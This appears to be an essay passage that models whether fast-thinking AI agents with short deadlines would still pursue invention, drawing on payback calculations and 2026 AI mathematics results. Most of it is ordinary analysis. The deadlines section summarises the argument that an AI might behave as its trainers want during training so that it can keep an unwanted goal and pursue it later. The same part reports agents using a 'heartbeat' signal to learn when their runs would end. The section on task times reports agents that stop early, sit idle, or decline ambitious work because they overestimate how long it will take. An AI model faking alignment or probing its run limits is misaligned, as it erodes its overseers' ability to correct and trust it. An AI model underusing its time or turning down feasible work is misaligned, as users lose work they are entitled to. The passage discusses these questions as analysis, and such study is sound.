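Even an agent that guesses at random cuts the time nearly in half, because half its guesses are right. An agent with a close deadline might also prepare for some of its own mistakes. If its predictions are right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), following them gives it a 39% chance of finishing within one month. Preparing for any single wrong prediction as well takes 55 experiments and raises the chance to 77%. Preparing for up to two takes 175 experiments and raises it to 95%. At that point the agent is nearly as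 fast as if it had prepared for every outcome, with about a sixth as many experiments.

Extra thinking time can improve these predictions. At s = 100, the AI has more than eight subjective years to study its data during each month of experiments. But an AI that can predict a result with 99% confidence has little to learn from the experiment and might reasonably skip it. It often learns most from the experiments it can't predict, and for those p may stay close to a half. Running many experiments at once also requires coordination, which can limit the gain much as it does in AI research.

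None of this helps when an experiment needs something that an earlier one has to produce. An AI may be certain that a new alloy will work, but it can't test a blade made from the alloy until some of the alloy exists. If k of the nine steps from one experiment to the next involve a delivery of this kind, the average duration is

1 + k + (9 − k)(1 − p)

months. With three such steps and p = 0.9, the project takes 4.6 months. Perfect prediction would reduce this only to four months, and so would an unlimited number of experiments. Drexler's route to nanotechnology looks like this kind of project, because each generation of devices has to exist before it can help to make the next.

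### Paying for speed

Hanson argues that fields that depend only moderately on the speed of physical processes can compensate by spending more, so their progress slows only modestly. He was responding to people who imagined a million emulated researchers, each thinking a million times faster than a person, completing centuries of AI research in a fraction of a second. He replied that the same researchers could speed up most other fields too. He gave no figures for the extra spending needed.

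The device from the payback model can supply some. At s = 100 it takes 2.04 years to pay back, including a year of trials and a year to recoup its cost. Suppose the trials account for a tenth of that cost, and that making them m times faster makes them m times more expensive. The payback period in years is then

0.94 + 1/m + 0.1m,

which is shortest when the trials run about 3.2 times faster. The device then pays back in 1.57 years, an improvement of almost a quarter. If half of the trial time is follow-up that money can't shorten, the best the agent can do is 1.89 years. If money can shorten only a tenth of the trial time, any extra spending delays payback.

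If the device earned ten times as much each year, the agent should spend enough to make the trials ten times faster, and the payback period would fall from 1.14 years to 0.33. So Hanson's claim seems right for fields where the results are valuable and money can shorten most of the delay. It is much weaker for a field like medicine, where much of the delay is waiting for something to happen in the body.

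The money may go toward a better instrument, which takes time to build. Suppose an AI's instrument does one test a month, and a new one would do one a day but take a year to build. If the AI needs 20 tests, it can do 12 on the old instrument during that year and the other eight on the new one over the next eight days, finishing in a little over 12 months instead of 20. If it needs 12 or fewer, it can finish them on the old instrument by the time the new one is ready. Yudkowsky expects a fast AI to look for quicker ways of acting on the world as early as it can. That is a good plan when the AI has many experiments to run, but an AI with less than a year left would have to use the old instrument.

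### Which delays remain

Thought and money shorten different delays, and some delays resist both.

| Cause of delay | What thought can do | What money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests whose results follow from existing data | Make them unnecessary | Buy access to the data |
| Repeated redesign | Reduce the number of rounds and predict their results | Run several branches at once |
| Queues for equipment | Send fewer requests | Add equipment |
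| Other people's approval | Prepare a clearer case | Pay for more reviewers, if the rules allow it |
| Making a tool or material for the next step | Find a design that is quicker to make | Speed up construction, up to a point |
| Growth, curing and follow-up | Find a quicker test that predicts the result | Very little |

The same delay can belong in different rows, depending on its details. Suppose the four months of trial builds for the AI's metal-parts machine consist of four one-month builds, and the AI can predict each result 80% of the time. If it has room to start all four at once, the builds take an average of 1.6 months, and it makes about five instead of four. With a week for the design, the project then takes a little over 1.8 months. The AI also loses less production, so it needs only about another 1.8 months at the doubled rate to make it up. Leaving aside the cost of the extra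 build, the payback period is therefore about 3.7 months rather than eight and a half. But if each build needs a part that only the previous version of the machine can make, the AI still has to wait the full four months.

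## Whether short deadlines still reward invention

Even a payback period of 3.7 months is too long for an AI with one month left. But an AI with a short deadline may still have reason to do some research, so giving an AI only short-lived goals may not keep it from seeking better technology.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar argument about survival. A robot that wants only to fetch a coffee has a reason to keep itself running, but only until it has done so. An agent with broader goals would have reasons to survive and to gather tools and resources over a much longer time.

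Applied to research, the argument has three premises. First, gains after the deadline are worth nothing to the agent. Second, research uses resources now and brings gains later. Third, when the deadline is close, the gains from every research project come too late to make up for the resources it uses.

Fast thinking can't make late gains valuable, because their value depends on the agent's goal. But it does shorten the thinking a project needs before it recoups its investment, which undermines the claim that every project does so too late. The argument therefore fails as a general rule for fast thinkers, but it still holds for any project whose waiting and recoupment alone take longer than the deadline allows.

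Speed can also make research cheaper. Someone who runs a machine that needs a 30-second decision every minute has half of each minute left for inventing. An AI at s = 100 makes the same decision in 0.3 seconds and has more than 99% of its time left. It can work on an improvement without stopping production, so the project has to recoup little more than the cost of its tests and materials.

### Kinds of deadline

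An AI might face a due date, the end of a training episode, its own replacement or the arrival of a rival, and some of these discourage research more than others. A due date is the simplest case. If only parts made by December 31 count, the payback formula applies unchanged.

The end of a training episode is a deadline only for an AI that cares about nothing that happens afterward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* contrasts two ways an AI with an unwanted goal might plan. If it plans only a short way ahead, it pursues the goal during training, and training changes the goal. If it plans further ahead, it behaves as its trainers want, keeps its goal, and pursues it after training ends. The far-sighted AI could value an invention that had no benefit until long after the episode.

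An AI may also not know when its run will end, though knowing would help it decide whether to start a long project. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites an investigation of agents, apparently from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an outside "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would stop.

An AI's work can keep producing gains after developers replace the AI. Suppose that in five months developers will replace the AI that makes metal parts, and parts made after that still count. The new machine takes a little over four months to design and build, so the AI can finish it in time. The machine needs another four months to make up the lost production, but it can do that after the AI is replaced, provided that someone keeps it running. A successor with the same goal could even finish the research. OpenAI switched a large team of agents to a newer version of their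 model partway through a mathematical project in September 2026, and the project continued.

A rival's arrival is less predictable. Suppose that whoever finishes an invention first gets the whole gain, and that a rival will finish at a random time, after a year on average. An inventor who needs W/s + L years then has a chance of

e^(−(W/s + L))

of being first. For a project with two years of thinking and no waiting, that is 14% at human speed and 98% at s = 100. If the project also needs a year of tests, the chances are 5% and 36%, and no amount of speed can raise them above 37%.

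A rival can also be the reason to do the research. OpenAI began that September project on the day its researchers heard a rumor that others had solved two famous problems. Bostrom notes that some of today's reasons for developing technology come from arms races and would not apply to an AI without rivals.

### A week, a month, a year and ten years

At s = 100, a calendar week is nearly two subjective years and a month is more than eight. The table compares five illustrative projects at deadlines of a week, a month, a year and ten years, and gives the shortest deadline each project meets.

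The algorithm needs 1.25 years of thinking and recoups its cost in two days. The program needs the same amount of thinking plus 200 one-hour trials in sequence, and it recoups its cost in ten days. The machine for metal parts keeps its original figures. The chip needs a new factory, which builders start only after the design is ready, and it recoups its cost in two years. The drug is the one from the payback model.

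| Project | Payback at s = 1 | Payback at s = 100 | Shortest deadline met at s = 1 | Shortest deadline met at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 1.25 years | 6.6 days | Ten years | A week |
| Program with short trials | 1.3 years | 23 days | Ten years | A month |
| Machine built with existing equipment | 4.7 years | 8.5 months | Ten years | A year |
| Chip that needs a new factory | 9 years | 7 years | Ten years | Ten years |
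| Drug | 12 years | 10.02 years | None | None |

With a year left, a human should start none of these projects. With ten years left, a human should start all but the drug. A fast thinker's choice of projects depends more closely on the deadline. At human speed, the chip takes about seven times as long to pay back as the algorithm, but at s = 100 it takes nearly 400 times as long. A shorter deadline therefore changes which kind of research the AI should do, as well as how much. Even at s = 100, the drug misses the ten-year deadline by about a week.

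The same goal can call for different research as the deadline approaches. With a year left, the AI making metal parts can design a new machine. With a week left, it might write a better cutting program for the old one. Suppose the program takes as much thinking as a human does in three months, plus a day of tests during which the machine makes nothing, and then raises output by half. If the AI can think while the machine runs, it has the program ready in about two days, compared with about three months for a human, and the higher output makes up the lost production in another two days.

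But with some goals, an agent has nothing else to switch to. If it wants to cure a particular disease within a month, and the cure needs a year-long trial, eight subjective years of thinking about algorithms will not help unless they produce an algorithm that makes the trial unnecessary.

### A hundred agent-years in under four days

Mathematics in 2026 provides the best evidence of how much research can fit into a week. In September, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can, because under a smooth outside force the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

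About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, and they found the proof 88 hours after the first agent started. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 agent-years of work (an agent-year is one agent running for a calendar year). Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

Most of this came from the number of agents rather than their speed. They wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or 13 million each, with each averaging 41 tokens a second. That is roughly twelve times as fast as a person talks, so each agent wrote about as much as someone could say in six weeks of talking day and night. Token count is a crude measure of thinking, but by that measure the longest possible chain of reasoning was much closer to months than to a century.

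Some steps still had to be done in order. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and proved that these can break down too. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result to build on.

People had taken much longer on related work. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year, with help from Anthropic's models, on a method that other mathematicians had developed. In August they proved a different version of the Euler result. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's agents could read earlier mathematics in a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that data derived from the pair's use of its products helped improve its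 models. So the 88 hours, like Moderna's two days, don't include earlier work.

An agent with a week left also couldn't have counted on success. OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, and moved them to Navier–Stokes only when that problem began to look promising. But the Navier–Stokes result wasn't isolated. Scott Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* describes ten other significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had solved.

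Whether the proof was worth its cost depends on what the agent wanted. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it cost "millions of dollars". The prize was $1 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it. An agent that wanted only the prize money would have lost money, while one that wanted the proof itself would have gotten the full benefit as soon as the computer finished checking it.

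### Quick discoveries with slow payback

An agent that wants faster calculations needs more than a theorem about them. In October 2026, OpenAI published a new method for the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for n samples. The new one takes

n (log n)^(1 − ε)

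steps, where ε is 10^−13, as Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, explains. Cook calls the result amazing but says it has no practical value for now. For a million samples, log n is about 20, and 20^ε is larger than 1 by only about three parts in ten trillion. Even if each step cost the same in both methods, a calculation that now takes an hour would finish about a nanosecond sooner.

OpenAI's new method for multiplying whole numbers reduces the exponent by even less, 2^−182. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, still considers this an enormous theoretical advance. For large enough n, saving even a tiny power of log n exceeds everything that mathematicians had saved since 1971, but n may have to be extremely large. The new method builds on one that Harvey developed with Joris van der Hoeven. *Integer multiplication in nlogn time*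 (2019) gave estimates for that earlier method that applied only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits, where 1729^12 is about 7 × 10^38. Tuning might lower the threshold, but a standard software library still uses the 1971 method.

Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, applies the term to most, but not all, of the year's AI discoveries about algorithms. This isn't good evidence that AI can't find practical algorithms, because the researchers had asked how the required computation grows as inputs become ever larger. A method can do well on that measure without being useful at any input size people need.

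The theoretical speedup also grew quickly. By late November, OpenAI had reduced the computation needed for the Fourier transform to roughly n times the square root of log n. Maier (2026) calculates in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that this could make the transform four or five times faster at most for a million samples. But that estimate leaves out the constants, which the paper doesn't give, and the time spent moving data, which dominates in real programs. Nobody had yet written an implementation, so an agent that needed faster calculations within a month would have gained nothing from either result.

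Such an agent would do better to improve programs that already run, such as kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a graphics chip. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, treats tests of AI's skill at writing kernels as a sign of how well AI systems can help build themselves. Trials of a new kernel are short, and the gains begin with the next run. Suppose a better kernel takes 100 chip-days to find and cuts the work on 10,000 chips by 1%. It saves 100 chip-days every day, so it makes up for the search in one day. On 100 chips, that would take 100 days.

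An AI doesn't have to wait for people to understand a result before using it. Harvey, one of the few experts on the earlier multiplication method, worked hard for two weeks to understand a small part of the new paper. Claude Fable 5.1 could read it and answer detailed questions within minutes.

### Research for the current war

The United States faced a similar choice about research during the Second World War. Its Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to develop weapons, instruments and medical treatments. Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that OSRD generally chose applied research, small production runs and tests over basic science. James Conant, one of its leaders, explained that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that in this one "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good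 account".

The office also tried to reduce delays. It favored contractors that needed the fewest new staff, buildings and instruments. It could review a proposal within a week, and researchers often started work before anyone had signed the contract. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and the office extended them if the work was going well. When it was unsure which approach would succeed, it paid for several at once.

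Urgency didn't reduce the amount of research. The office's budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. Much of that increase reflects the higher value of a useful result rather than the deadline itself. Still, the case fits the table's pattern, in which a deadline shifts research toward work that produces useful results sooner.

Atomic fission was the main exception. It needed new science and new factories, but Roosevelt explicitly asked for the research, and the office ran it until the Army took over in 1943. The first bombs were ready in the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered and only weeks before Japan did. An enormous possible gain can justify a project that may miss its deadline. But the comparison with an AI is loose, because nobody knew when the war would end and the people involved also cared about what came after it.

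### Agents that overestimate their own task times

An agent can decide correctly only if it can predict how long its research will take, and language models predict this poorly. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically predicted about six times the actual duration, and GPT-4o nearly four times. Two small open models tended to predict too little time. When GPT-5 did longer tasks with software tools, most of its predictions were still five to ten times too high.

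Garikaparthi attributes the errors to the models learning from text about how long tasks take people, without direct information about their own speed. That speed depends on the chips a model runs on and can change when a customer selects a fast mode. Telling GPT-5 about one of its errors seemed to help, though it still misjudged some new tasks by a factor of two to four.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that newer models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) also made predictions that were mostly too high. People tend to underestimate when they plan.

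Monperrus argues that such errors make coding agents turn down valuable work. An agent decides whether to continue by comparing the remaining effort with the remaining budget. If it thinks a few minutes of work will take two weeks, it stops to ask permission or makes a smaller repair instead. Small jobs still get done because even their inflated estimates fit the budget, so the error mainly rules out ambitious ones. In one example, Claude estimated three to four weeks for a feature that took a day. Monperrus's examples are anecdotes, and the timing experiments didn't test whether wrong estimates change which projects an agent chooses.

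Under the payback model, overestimating thinking time would probably do the most harm to thought-bound research, where a fast thinker has its greatest advantage. Suppose an AI at s = 100 overestimates its thinking time fivefold. The algorithm in the table needs 4.6 days of thinking, but the AI expects 23, so it rejects a project whose true payback period is under a week. For the machine, the same error adds only two months to the expected payback period, which still meets a one-year deadline. An AI could avoid much of the error by recording how long its past tasks took and consulting the record, as Monperrus recommends.

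Some agents also leave much of their time unused. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for three lengths of time. At the longest length, Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It used extra time better on open-ended work, which most research resembles. Astra kept much closer to the requested times, but in 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed, it had apparently finished and then sat idle.

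### What follows for technology as a convergent goal

Short deadlines weaken Bostrom's claim that many different agents would seek better technology less than the argument against it implies. A fast AI with a week left can still have good reason to improve its software. Someone who gave an AI only week-long goals to keep it from inventing anything might stop it from developing new factories and drugs, but not new algorithms.

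The AI might not do the research even if it would help. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue that thing, and argues that the second claim may be harder to establish. A person may refuse to set aside moral scruples even for a great advantage. Similarly, an AI might leave a useful invention alone because nobody asked for it, or because it wrongly expects the work to take three weeks.

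The size of the opportunity matters too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that theories of convergent goals are more likely to predict what AIs do if those AIs have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Something similar is probably true of technology. Agents with almost any goal would have a reason to double their speed if they could do it within an hour, but very few would have a reason to pursue a 1% improvement that arrives the day before the deadline.

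An agent can also want better technology without wanting to invent it. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Similarly, an agent that can buy a machine or copy a program may have little need to invent one. A short deadline makes these alternatives more attractive. With an hour left, an AI at s = 100 has about four subjective days, enough to write a small program, but if a good one already exists, the AI can download it in seconds.
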